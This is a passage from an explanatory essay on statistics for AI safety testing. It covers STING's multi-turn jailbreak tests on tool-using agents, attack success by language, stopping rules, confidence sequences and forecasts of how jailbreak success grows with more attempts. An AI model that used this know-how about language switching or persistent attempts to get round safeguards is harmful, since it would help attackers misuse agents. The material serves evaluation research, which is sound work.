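*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to red-team testing. Its automated framework, STING, pursues a harmful task over a conversation with an agent that can use software tools. The tests used 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 prompt instances. For each instance, STING tried up to ten strategies, with up to ten conversational turns per strategy, and stopped at the first one that succeeded. Each strategy counts as one attempt. If all ten fail, the instance is right-censored.

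Talokar and colleagues plot the discovery function, which is the share of instances broken within a given number of strategies, or one minus the survival function. They summarize each curve by adding up its heights from strategy 1 to strategy 10, and call the sum Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. This equals the average score per instance, where an instance scores 10 if the first strategy breaks it, 1 if only the tenth does, and 0 if none of the ten breaks it. Our ten scenarios would score 3.9.

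The measure can distinguish between models with the same final success rate. If half of one model's scenarios break at the first attempt and half of another's break at the tenth, both models have a 50 percent attack success rate at 10 attempts, but the first model scores 5 and the second scores 0.5.

Five models from 2025 took the test in English:

| Model | Attack success rate at 10 | AgentHarm score |
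|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 32.3 |

The success rates for DeepSeek and Claude are averages over two halves of the prompts, which the paper lists separately. The AgentHarm score measures how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, using handwritten checks on its actions. The models rank in the same order on the restricted-mean measure, with Qwen3-Next the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest. The order was also the same at other numbers of strategies.

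Every instance had the same cap, so the Kaplan-Meier curves in this study are running totals of the share of instances broken, and Greenwood's formula reduces to the ordinary standard error of a proportion. The curves still show how quickly each model was broken.

The error bars are probably too narrow. The paper's appendix describes the instances as independent, but each group contains four wordings of the same behaviour, so their results are probably correlated. The design effect is 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ were 0.5, the 176 instances would be equivalent to about 70 independent ones, and if the four wordings always gave the same result, they would be equivalent to 44. For GPT-5.1, the margin of error would grow from about 7 points to as much as 15.

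The top and bottom of the ranking stay the same after this correction, but the 15.5-point gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude is less certain. If we treat the two sets of results as separate samples, the 95 percent margin of error on their difference is about 10 points if instances are independent and about 20 in the worst case. A paired comparison might give a smaller margin, because both models faced the same behaviours. The simplest fix would be to compute the intervals by resampling whole behaviours instead of single instances.

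A discovery curve also depends on the attacker. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the model that plans STING's strategies with a weaker one, and also replaced the models in its other roles, Qwen3-Next's average AgentHarm score over three languages fell from 69.7 to 58.8. Replacing only the models in the other roles hardly changed the score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that an attack success rate estimates a quantity defined by a particular set of attacks and criterion for success. Two rates are comparable only if both the attacks and the criterion match. Talokar and colleagues decline to compare STING's success rate with that of an earlier framework because the earlier framework defines success differently.

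Rates should also be compared at the same attempt budget. The paper fits hazard ratios for seven attack languages and also reports a combined rate, which counts an instance as broken if it broke in any of them. For GPT-5.1 the combined rate is 77 percent, compared with 44 percent in English alone. Talokar and colleagues present this as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages. But the combined rate allows up to 70 attempts instead of 10, and some of the rise would probably have appeared if STING had run its English attempts seven times.

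### When to stop

STING stops each instance at the first success, which suits a study of how soon models break but is a poor way to measure a rate from one series of attempts. If the first success comes at attempt N, the obvious estimate of the rate is 1/N, and early successes inflate it. With a true rate of 10 percent, the estimate averages 26 percent. Pooling many scenarios, as STING does, largely corrects this.

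Testers can also plan to continue until they have seen a fixed number of failures, k. Suppose a long series of independent attempts produces its fifth failure at attempt 58. If the testers had planned to make 58 attempts, the estimated failure rate is 5/58, or 8.6 percent, and the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 17.3 percent. If they had planned to stop at the fifth failure, an unbiased estimate is (k − 1)/(N − 1) = 4/57, where N is the number of attempts, or 7.0 percent, and the upper bound is 15.3 percent. The estimates differ, even though the results are identical, because under the second plan the last attempt was bound to be a failure and so should not count against the system in the same way. In practice, the second plan also needs a cap on attempts, because a test of a very safe system might otherwise never end.

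Both plans are legitimate if the testers settle on them beforehand, but not if they watch the results and stop once they like what they see. Suppose a system's true harm rate is exactly 1 percent, and testers want to show at 95 percent confidence that it is lower. 299 trials without a failure would be enough. If they have seen a failure by then, they continue to 473 trials, where the ordinary bound allows one failure, then to 628 with two allowed, and then to 773 with three.

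| Looks allowed | Trials at the last look | Chance of wrongly passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 473 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 628 | 9.3% |
| 4 | 773 | 10.7% |

Each bound is correct for a test of that size planned in advance. But the testers have four chances to be wrong, and they stop at the first favorable result. With an unlimited budget, they would be certain to pass the system eventually.

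Bayesian statisticians reply that the reason for stopping makes no difference, because the updated distribution for the harm rate depends only on the prior and the data. Pilditch (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, relies on this principle in *Knowing When to Stop*. His software ends a test when the Bayesian interval for a model's score is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide. In nine test settings, it would have cut the number of planned trials by between 57 and 97 percent, and the scores moved by less than 0.01 on average.

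The reply is sound, but it concerns what to believe about a system given a prior, while the table shows how often a system with a 1 percent harm rate gets through. A regulator would surely care about the table. The accuracy of the Bayesian intervals also depends on the model behind them. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 percent of the time did so about 80 percent of the time.

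The default width is also far too large for rare harms. With a uniform prior and no failures, a 97 percent interval shrinks below 5 percentage points after 68 trials. Pilditch recognized that testing could stop before a rare event had time to occur, so for estimated rates below 1 percent the software multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. That would raise the 68 trials to 348, which is still too few to tell us much about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. His main experiment never triggered this safeguard because its lowest score was about 5 percent, but he tested the safeguard separately.

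### Intervals that survive repeated looks

A confidence sequence allows testers to look as often as they like. It gives a new interval after every trial, and the 95 percent guarantee covers all of them together:

P(the true rate lies inside every interval, for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is guaranteed only at one sample size chosen in advance. Testers who want to stop at any point need a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a guarantee that covers all sample sizes at once. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a sequence is valid at all times if and only if it is valid under every stopping rule. The less obvious half of the proof uses the hardest rule to satisfy, which is to stop the first time the interval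 is wrong. If the guarantee holds under that rule, the interval is unlikely ever to be wrong.

One way to build such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) allots a share 6δ/(π²n²) of the total error δ to the look after trial n, so the shares never exceed δ in total, however long the test runs. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray, to turn each share into a margin of error. After 520 trials the margin is ±12.7 percentage points, about twice the ±6.0 points for a single planned look. This is nearly useless for rare harms, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little results vary when almost all of them are safe.

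In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build their confidence sequences from running scores, a method that suits rare events better. In a simple version, each candidate harm rate has a score that starts at 1. After each trial, we multiply the score by the probability of the result under some rival rate, chosen beforehand, and divide by its probability under the candidate. If the candidate is the true rate, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The confidence sequence keeps the candidates whose scores have never reached 20.

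With a candidate rate of 1 percent and a rival rate of zero, each clean trial multiplies the score by 1/0.99. The score passes 20 after 299 clean trials, the same number an ordinary bound requires. A single failure sets it to zero permanently. Testers can therefore check a clean test as often as they like without needing extra trials, provided they accept that one failure ends their chance of passing the system. They need extra trials only if they want the option of continuing after a failure.

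The price depends on how they choose the rivals. Spreading the weight evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent lets the score recover after failures, but raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 984. Putting half the weight on zero and spreading only the other half brings it down to 367. For 520 clean trials, the upper bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound on the harm rate | Still valid if testers may continue after a failure |
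|---|---|---|
| Ordinary one-sided bound | 0.57% | No |
| Running score, half the weight on zero | 0.71% | Yes |
| Running score, weight spread evenly | 1.8% | Yes |
| Hoeffding with rationed error | 12.7% | Yes |

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, found that a well-designed sequence can stay less than twice as wide as an ordinary large-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. For a rare harm, the increase in width can be much smaller or much larger than that, as the table shows. Some confidence sequences hold only approximately, in large samples, a distinction *Confidence Horizons* (2026) makes. This matters here because even a large test may contain only two or three failures. None of these sequences corrects for a wrong trial unit or a judge that misses harm.

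With a valid confidence sequence, testers can write a stopping rule that does not favour either result. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes one for deciding whether a model's answers to a given question are reliable enough to show to users. Sampling stops with a pass when the upper limit falls below the tolerated error rate, and with a fail when the lower limit rises above it. If the budget runs out before either happens, the verdict is "undecided" and the user gets no answer. A capped safety test could report its results in the same way. A system close to the tolerated rate would often be reported as undecided.

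## What does a hazard model add, and when does it mislead?

The hazard is the risk that a scenario breaks at the next attempt, given that it has lasted so far. We can calculate it from the survival curve and vice versa, so the two contain the same information, but the hazard is more convenient when testers want to know what raises the risk or how risky the next few attempts are. In the earlier example of ten scenarios, one that is still unbroken after attempt 7 has an estimated 25 percent chance of breaking in the next two attempts, because survival falls from 58.3 to 43.75 percent.

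*Time-To-Inconsistency* turns this calculation into a warning system for chatbots that abandon correct answers under pressure from a user. At each turn, a survival model estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, and a high estimate triggers an alert. When tested on past conversations, the system gave an alert before the failure in 76 percent of the 88 that failed. It also gave an alert in 19 percent of the 52 that did not fail. Most alerts were correct, but at the same alert rates, most would be false if fewer than 20 percent of conversations failed. If 1 in 1,000 failed, there would be about 250 false alerts for every correct one.

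To fit a hazard model, we can give each attempt its own row of data, with a 1 if the scenario failed at that attempt and a 0 if it did not. The ten scenarios produce 58 rows, five of which contain a 1. A censored run contributes zeros up to the point where it stopped. Bogdanov and colleagues fit a logistic regression to rows of this kind:

log[h / (1 − h)] = α_t + βx

The term α_t gives each step its own baseline risk, x describes the experimental condition, and β measures how much the condition shifts the risk. Without x, the fitted hazards equal the Kaplan-Meier hazards.

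### When the average hazard falls

The average hazard among unbroken scenarios can fall even when no scenario becomes safer. For example, if half the scenarios in a test break with probability 0.2 at every attempt and half with probability 0.01, the average hazard falls from 10.5 percent at the first attempt to 3.0 percent at the eleventh. It falls because most of the scenarios with the higher probability have broken by then. These make up half the scenarios at the start but only 11 percent of those still unbroken after ten attempts.

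We can infer from the falling hazard that each surviving scenario is now much less likely to be a weak one. The system itself hasn't changed, so a new scenario from the same mixture would start at 10.5 percent again.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) points out that released convicts become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free, and that this could happen even if no individual's risk ever changed. In the paper's illustration, 80 percent of a population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The average starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75. In another example, some devices are defective from the start and the others slowly wear out. The average hazard falls at first, as the defective ones fail, and rises later. A budget cap can end testing so early that only the fall is observed.

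An attacker who learns from each refusal makes the hazard rise with each attempt. If the chance of success starts at 1 percent and rises by one percentage point per attempt, the attacker succeeds within ten attempts in 43 percent of scenarios, compared with 10 percent if the chance stays at 1 percent. Differences in difficulty between scenarios lower the average hazard and can cancel out this rise, so a flat average hazard does not show that the attacker has learned nothing. A rising hazard can also have causes other than learning. *Time-To-Inconsistency* reports that the risk accelerated over eight turns, even though the follow-up messages came from fixed templates.

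Testers can check whether scenarios differ by making two fresh, independent attempts at each one. If every scenario had a 10.5 percent chance of breaking on each attempt, both attempts would succeed in 1.1 percent of scenarios. In the mixture above, both would succeed in 2.0 percent, because the weak scenarios are more likely to break twice.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The same statistical problem has arisen in research on how often AI agents finish long tasks, although most failures there are not harms. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave agents 170 tasks, mainly in software, and compared their success rates with the time each task takes a human.

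Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, the half-life T:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Ord bases the model on the idea that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time is about a third of its half-life, the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that the 80 percent length is a quarter to a sixth of the 50 percent length.

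In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k]

Here λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was 0.37. The value of k matters most for high reliability. An agent with a 50 percent success rate on one-hour tasks would reach 99 percent on tasks of 52 seconds if its hazard were constant, but only on tasks of about 3 seconds if k were 0.6. Ord considers such estimates deeply uncertain, since the curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length for 99 percent success that is 20 times as long as the Weibull's.

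The hazard may not fall during a task, even when the success curve seems to show that it does. Ord's 2025 paper warned in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, would produce the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves the stronger claim that, if tasks can differ in difficulty, such a curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task.

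Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. Suppose the chance of success on a task of length t and difficulty Z is exp[−Z(t/s)^k], where s is a fixed time scale. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, exp[−2Z(t/s)^k], which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If k is 0.5, the matching length is four hours, and if k is 2, it is about 85 minutes. The mixture of difficulties doesn't affect the comparison, as long as it is the same at every task length.

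Zhao found no model in METR's records of repeated runs whose 95 percent interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. In the earlier of two data releases, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for the five strongest models. In the later release, they indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured rather than estimated human times.

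Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a one-hour task may not resemble the first hour of a two-hour task, and METR never tested the same task at several lengths. A value of k above 1 could mean that agents' errors compound, or that longer tasks are harder per minute. It seems safe to say, though, that METR's success curves do not show agents becoming more reliable as they work.

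*On economics of ASI agents*, a forum post, uses the falling hazard curve to argue against dividing a long plan among several agents, because each new agent would restart at the high initial failure rate. But if the curve falls only because tasks differ in difficulty, a new agent that takes over an easy task will have the same low hazard as the agent it replaces.

### Hazard ratios in the STING study

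Talokar and colleagues used a hazard model to ask whether AI agents are easier to misuse in some languages than in others. Their model is the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(s | x) = h0(s) × exp(βx)

Here h0(s) is the hazard at strategy s in English, the reference language, and x is 1 for an attack in, say, Telugu and 0 for one in English. The hazard ratio is exp(β). A ratio of 0.5 means an agent that has resisted so far is half as likely to give way at the next strategy in Telugu as in English.

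The model can estimate β without specifying h0. Each time an attack succeeds, the calculation compares it with the attacks still under way. If one English and one Telugu attack remain and one of them succeeds, a hazard ratio of 0.5 means the chance it was the Telugu one is 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or one third, whatever the value of h0. This reasoning assumes that no two attacks succeed at the same time. With only ten strategies, many do, and software usually handles these ties by approximation.

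Talokar and colleagues also stratified the model, which means that each harmful behaviour has its own baseline hazard. The comparison between languages then takes place within each behaviour, so differences in difficulty between behaviours do not distort it. These are their 95 percent intervals for the hazard ratios:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
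| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1. If language made no difference, we would expect about one to do so by chance. A strict correction for 18 comparisons widens each interval to 99.7 percent confidence, and only two still exclude 1: Telugu on Qwen3-Next, at about 0.38 to 0.85, and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash, whose lower limit is barely above 1. GPT-5.1 shows no clear differences, but its intervals are too wide to rule them out. Its Hindi interval includes a hazard nearly twice that for English.

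Qwen3-Next's low hazard ratio in Telugu may reflect imperfect tool use rather than refusal, so it may not mean that the model is safer in Telugu. Telugu had one of the model's two highest AgentHarm scores, which means the agent carried out more of the harmful task than in most other languages. From the transcripts, Talokar and colleagues conclude that the agent often called the right tools but used them imperfectly, so the output did not achieve the attacker's goal and STING did not count a success.

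A hazard ratio can also make a difference in success rates look larger than it is. The middle of the Telugu interval is about 0.57. Under proportional hazards, the share of prompts that survive in Telugu is the English share raised to the power of the hazard ratio. In English, 15 percent of the prompts survived all ten strategies, so if all behaviours were alike, 0.15^0.57, or 34 percent, would survive in Telugu. The share broken would fall from 85 to 66 percent, which is a reduction of less than a quarter, rather than the 43 percent that a ratio of 0.57 might suggest.

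### How a working safeguard can seem to stop working

The Cox model assumes that the hazard ratio is the same at every attempt. *Time-To-Inconsistency* found that this assumption does not hold for the strongest predictor of failure, an abrupt change between one user message and the next. For GPT-4o, the estimated hazard ratio for such changes was about 4.7, but the effect varies from turn to turn, so a single number cannot describe it. The paper's Cox models also had nearly twice the prediction error of its accelerated failure time models, which assume that a feature stretches or shrinks the time to failure.

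A hazard ratio can change even when the effect on each scenario is constant. This can happen, for example, when a safeguard halves both hazards in the mixture of scenarios with hazards of 0.2 and 0.01.

| Attempt | Average hazard without safeguard | Average hazard with safeguard | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 5.3% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 0.70 |
| 11 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.01 |
| 21 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 1.29 |

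The safeguard halves the risk in every scenario at every attempt, but it seems useless by attempt 11 and harmful by attempt 21. This is because it keeps more of the weak scenarios unbroken, and these raise the average hazard among the survivors. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that even a randomized experiment has this problem, because the two groups are no longer comparable when the analysis includes only survivors.

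*How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) demonstrates the same effect with invented trials of a breast cancer drug and recommends comparing survival curves instead. Here the curves correctly show that the safeguard helps. After 20 attempts, 59 percent of scenarios have broken without it and 49 percent with it. Stratifying by scenario also works, because it compares each scenario only with itself, but testers must run every scenario both with and without the safeguard.

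Dumas and Stensrud list Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*, among the hazard ratio's defenders. They also accept that it approximates the ratio of risks when events are rare. But the approximation requires events to be rare in every scenario, and harm from AI systems can be rare overall while concentrated in a few. Suppose only 1 scenario in 1,000 can break, and a safeguard cuts the hazard there from 0.2 to 0.1 per attempt. The hazard ratio across all scenarios then climbs from 0.5 at the first attempt to 1.6 by attempt 11.

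### Scenarios that may never fail

Some scenarios may be impossible to break. A model that allows for this divides the scenarios into a share c that never fails and a remainder with an ordinary survival function S_u:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t)

Capped data makes it very hard to distinguish scenarios that never fail from those that fail very slowly. Suppose half the scenarios in a test have a hazard of 0.2 per attempt, and the other half either never break or break on average once in 10,000 attempts. After ten attempts, 44.6 percent of all scenarios will have broken in the first case and 44.7 percent in the second. No realistic test could detect that difference. After 100,000 attempts, though, the figures would be 50 percent and nearly 100 percent.

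Vaupel and Yashin make the same point about divorce rates, which rise in the early years of marriage and then fall. The pattern could arise because some couples are immune to divorce, or because they are merely at low risk. In the STING test, 71 percent of prompts failed to break Claude Sonnet 4.5 within ten strategies, and we can't tell from the results how many of them would eventually break it. Software will still produce an estimate of c, but the estimate depends mainly on the shape the analyst assumes for S_u.

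### Products that enter the record late

The data can also be incomplete at the start. Researchers who begin tracking AI products long after launch will miss those that companies have already withdrawn. Statisticians call this delayed entry, a form of truncation.

Suppose 100 chatbots launch on the same day. Half have a 20 percent chance each month of an incident serious enough to force their withdrawal, and half have a 1 percent chance. Researchers who start a tracker after ten months find about 51 still on the market, and see about 9 of them withdrawn over the next ten months. Dividing those withdrawals by the total months the tracked chatbots have spent on the market since launch gives a rate of 0.9 percent per month. This is too low because it includes the first ten months, and any chatbot withdrawn in those months never entered the tracker.

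The remedy is to count time at risk only from entry. This gives 2.0 percent per month, which is correct for months 11 to 20 but does not cover the first ten months, when the danger was greatest. The true rate over all twenty months was 5.1 percent.

To estimate the early hazard, the researchers need products that launched after the tracker began, and they have to assume that newer products resemble older ones. The calculation at each age should include only the products under observation at that age. There may be very few at the youngest ages. If the only product under observation in its first month fails, the Kaplan-Meier curve drops to zero and stays there.

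The correction also assumes that products enter the tracker for reasons unrelated to their risk. *A novel framework for classification of selection processes in epidemiological research* describes studies that people can join only after an "index event", such as falling ill. A tracker that adds a chatbot only after it has made the news for causing harm would select products in the same way, and counting from entry would not correct for that.

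### Repeated events and competing outcomes

A model of time to first failure leaves out later failures for the same user. If 4 of 1,000 users receive a total of 20 harmful responses in a month, the model counts only 4, but a harm rate per response has to include all 20. To count repeated events, analysts can keep observing each user after the first event, divide each month's events by the number of users still under observation, and add up the results over time. They should calculate the margin of error by resampling users rather than responses, because 20 events among 4 people are much weaker evidence than 20 independent events.

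Differences between scenarios can make one failure appear to raise the chance of another even when it has no effect. In the mixture of hazards of 0.2 and 0.01, the chance of failure at the first attempt is 10.5 percent. Among scenarios that have just failed, the chance of failure at the next fresh attempt is 19 percent, because nearly all of them have the 0.2 hazard.

A run can also end in a way that makes the harm impossible, such as when the agent finishes its task safely or a monitoring system shuts it down. These are competing outcomes, and treating them as ordinary censoring gives the wrong answer to most practical questions. For example, an agent might have a 2 percent chance of causing harm and an 8 percent chance of finishing safely at each step. If we treat the finished runs as censored, the estimated chance of harm within 20 steps is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33 percent, which would be right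 only if the agent could never finish.

The actual chance of harm is the sum, over all steps, of the chance that the run is still going multiplied by the chance of harm at that step:

P(harm by step 20) = sum of 0.9^(t − 1) × 0.02 for t = 1 to 20 = 17.6 percent

The harm rate per run therefore depends on both how quickly the agent finishes and how dangerous each step is. If developers raised the chance of finishing safely at each step from 8 to 16 percent, harm per run would fall to about 11 percent, even though the hazard of harm stayed the same.

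## Can a small test predict failures at deployment scale?

A developer might test a chatbot on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send millions a day. The simplest forecast multiplies the harm rate in the test by the expected number of queries. If 1 in 10,000 test responses were harmful, the forecast for 2 million queries a day would be about 200 harmful responses a day.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sends each test prompt to a model many times, treats every response as an independent trial, and estimates the probability that a response fails. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation because responses may be correlated, for example through shared server conditions. Correlation would make the margins of error too narrow.

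Correlation changes how failures are spread over time, but not their expected number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. That makes one harmful output a day on average. If the outputs are independent, about 37 percent of days will have none. If harmful outputs come in bursts of ten, about 90 percent of days will have none, and most of the others will have ten.

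When a test finds no failures, multiplying its estimated failure rate by the number of queries in deployment is little help in predicting harm. If 520 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 percent. At a million queries a day, that allows anywhere from zero to 5,700 harmful responses a day.

More accurate forecasts require more information from each test, and the right method depends on which kind of use grows after release. An attacker may make thousands more attempts at one harmful task. Ordinary users may send millions of queries unlike any in the test. A query that produced only safe answers in testing may produce a harmful one if it is repeated a million times.

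### More attempts at the same scenario

The average success rate per attempt is not enough to forecast how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. In the earlier mixture, half the scenarios break with probability 0.2 per attempt and half with probability 0.01. Twenty attempts, each at a randomly chosen scenario, have an 89 percent chance of at least one success, but the chance falls to 59 percent if all twenty target the same randomly chosen scenario, because it may be one of the hard ones.

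SABER, a forecasting method from January 2026, replaces the two groups with a continuous range. It assumes that the chance θ of breaking a scenario on one attempt follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Its density is

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the number that makes the total probability equal 1. A scenario with chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. To average this over all scenarios, we multiply it by the density and integrate. The multiplication only raises the second exponent by N, so the result is a ratio of two such constants:

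1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here ASR@N is the attack success rate at N, the share of scenarios that break within N attempts. When N is large, the ratio is close to a power law:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α)

The constant C depends on α and β. The power law arises because the scenarios still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with θ below about 1/N. The share of scenarios with θ below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the unbroken share is proportional to (1/N)^α.

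SABER's main version gets rid of C by starting from a success rate that testers have measured. Dividing the formula at N attempts by the same formula at n attempts gives the anchored estimator:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 40 percent of scenarios break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in attempts then divides the unbroken share by 10^0.3, or about 2. That share falls from 60 percent at 100 attempts to 30 percent at 1,000 and 15 percent at 10,000, so about 85 percent of scenarios break within 10,000 attempts. If every scenario instead had the same constant chance of breaking on each attempt, nearly 100 percent would break within 10,000.

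The forecast depends on α, which testers estimate from how the number of successes varies between scenarios:

| Attempts | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 | One shared rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 70% | 76% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 85% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 96% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The errors are tolerable when we use the formula to predict how many scenarios will break, but much larger when we use it to estimate how many attempts it takes to break 95 percent of them. That estimate is about 400,000 attempts with α at 0.3, 50,000 with α at 0.4 and 25 million with α at 0.2.

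#### How well SABER predicted 1,000 attempts

SABER's developers made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three automated attackers, two models and two judges. They then used the method to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request. Across the 12 combinations, the forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the worst was off by about 6 points.

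The comparison method's predictions were off by 12.04 points on average. It treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it predicts that a request that never succeeded in the test never will. A request with a true success rate of 0.5 percent has a 61 percent chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

This is a good result on a fairly easy test. The forecasts extrapolated by only one order of magnitude, and in eight of the 12 combinations attacks succeeded on more than 90 percent of requests within 1,000 attempts, so a forecast could not have been much too high. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is close to the current frontier. Against a well-defended system, attacks might succeed on only three of 159 requests in 100 attempts, which would be too few to estimate α well. SABER's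 forecasts were also too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and for a safety estimate, understating the risk is worse than overstating it.

The testing budget may be better spent on more requests than on more attempts at each one. In one simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

However the attempts are allocated, the forecast still requires the main assumption, which is the shape of the Beta distribution. A capped test can hardly distinguish scenarios that break very rarely from those that never break, but a forecast for 10,000 attempts depends on how many there are of each. The estimate of that split comes mostly from the assumed shape. Under a pure Beta distribution, every scenario eventually breaks, but an extension of SABER allows for a share that never does.

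#### When the hardest scenario bends the curve

Running a much longer test would seem to settle the matter, but it can mislead too. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, points out that the unbroken share in a set of P scenarios is an average of P curves, each of which falls exponentially. While many scenarios remain, the average can look like a power law. After enough attempts, only the hardest scenario in the set still matters, and the unbroken share is roughly

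(1 − p)^N / P

where p is that scenario's chance of breaking on each attempt. If p is 1 in 1,000, this quantity shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 between 10,000 and 20,000 attempts. A power law with α at 0.3 would fall by only a fifth.

Biroli found such a bend in tests with 400 prompts and up to 10,000 attempts at each. The exponent corresponding to α jumped from about 2 to about 100. Earlier work had reported a similar change from a power law to an exponential, and Biroli argues that this change is caused by the size of the prompt set rather than by the model. In random subsets of the 400 prompts, the bend came later in larger subsets, as we would expect if the hardest prompt in each subset caused it.

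An analyst who fits a curve to the bend will forecast that nearly every new scenario breaks under heavy attack. A larger set would probably have included harder scenarios, so the share left unbroken would have fallen more slowly. The analyst should therefore check how many scenarios remain unbroken at the end of the fitted range. If only one or two remain, the curve describes those scenarios rather than the population.

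### More queries

Most users send many different queries rather than one query thousands of times, and a few of these may be far riskier than anything in the test. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 draws a harmful response half the time and the rest practically never do. A million queries would then produce about 50 harmful responses. But a test with 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the risky ones, however many times the testers repeat each query.

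In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk of the worst queries from the pattern among less risky ones. They begin with each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This is more informative than seeing one answer, because two queries may both get a safe response in the test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

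The next step is to convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel. Under this pattern, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line when the score is high enough:

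log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the test's ten highest scores. In a test with 1,000 queries, these run from roughly the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they extend the line to the score that only 1 query in n exceeds and convert that score back into a probability.

The double logarithm has a simple effect. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6) and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

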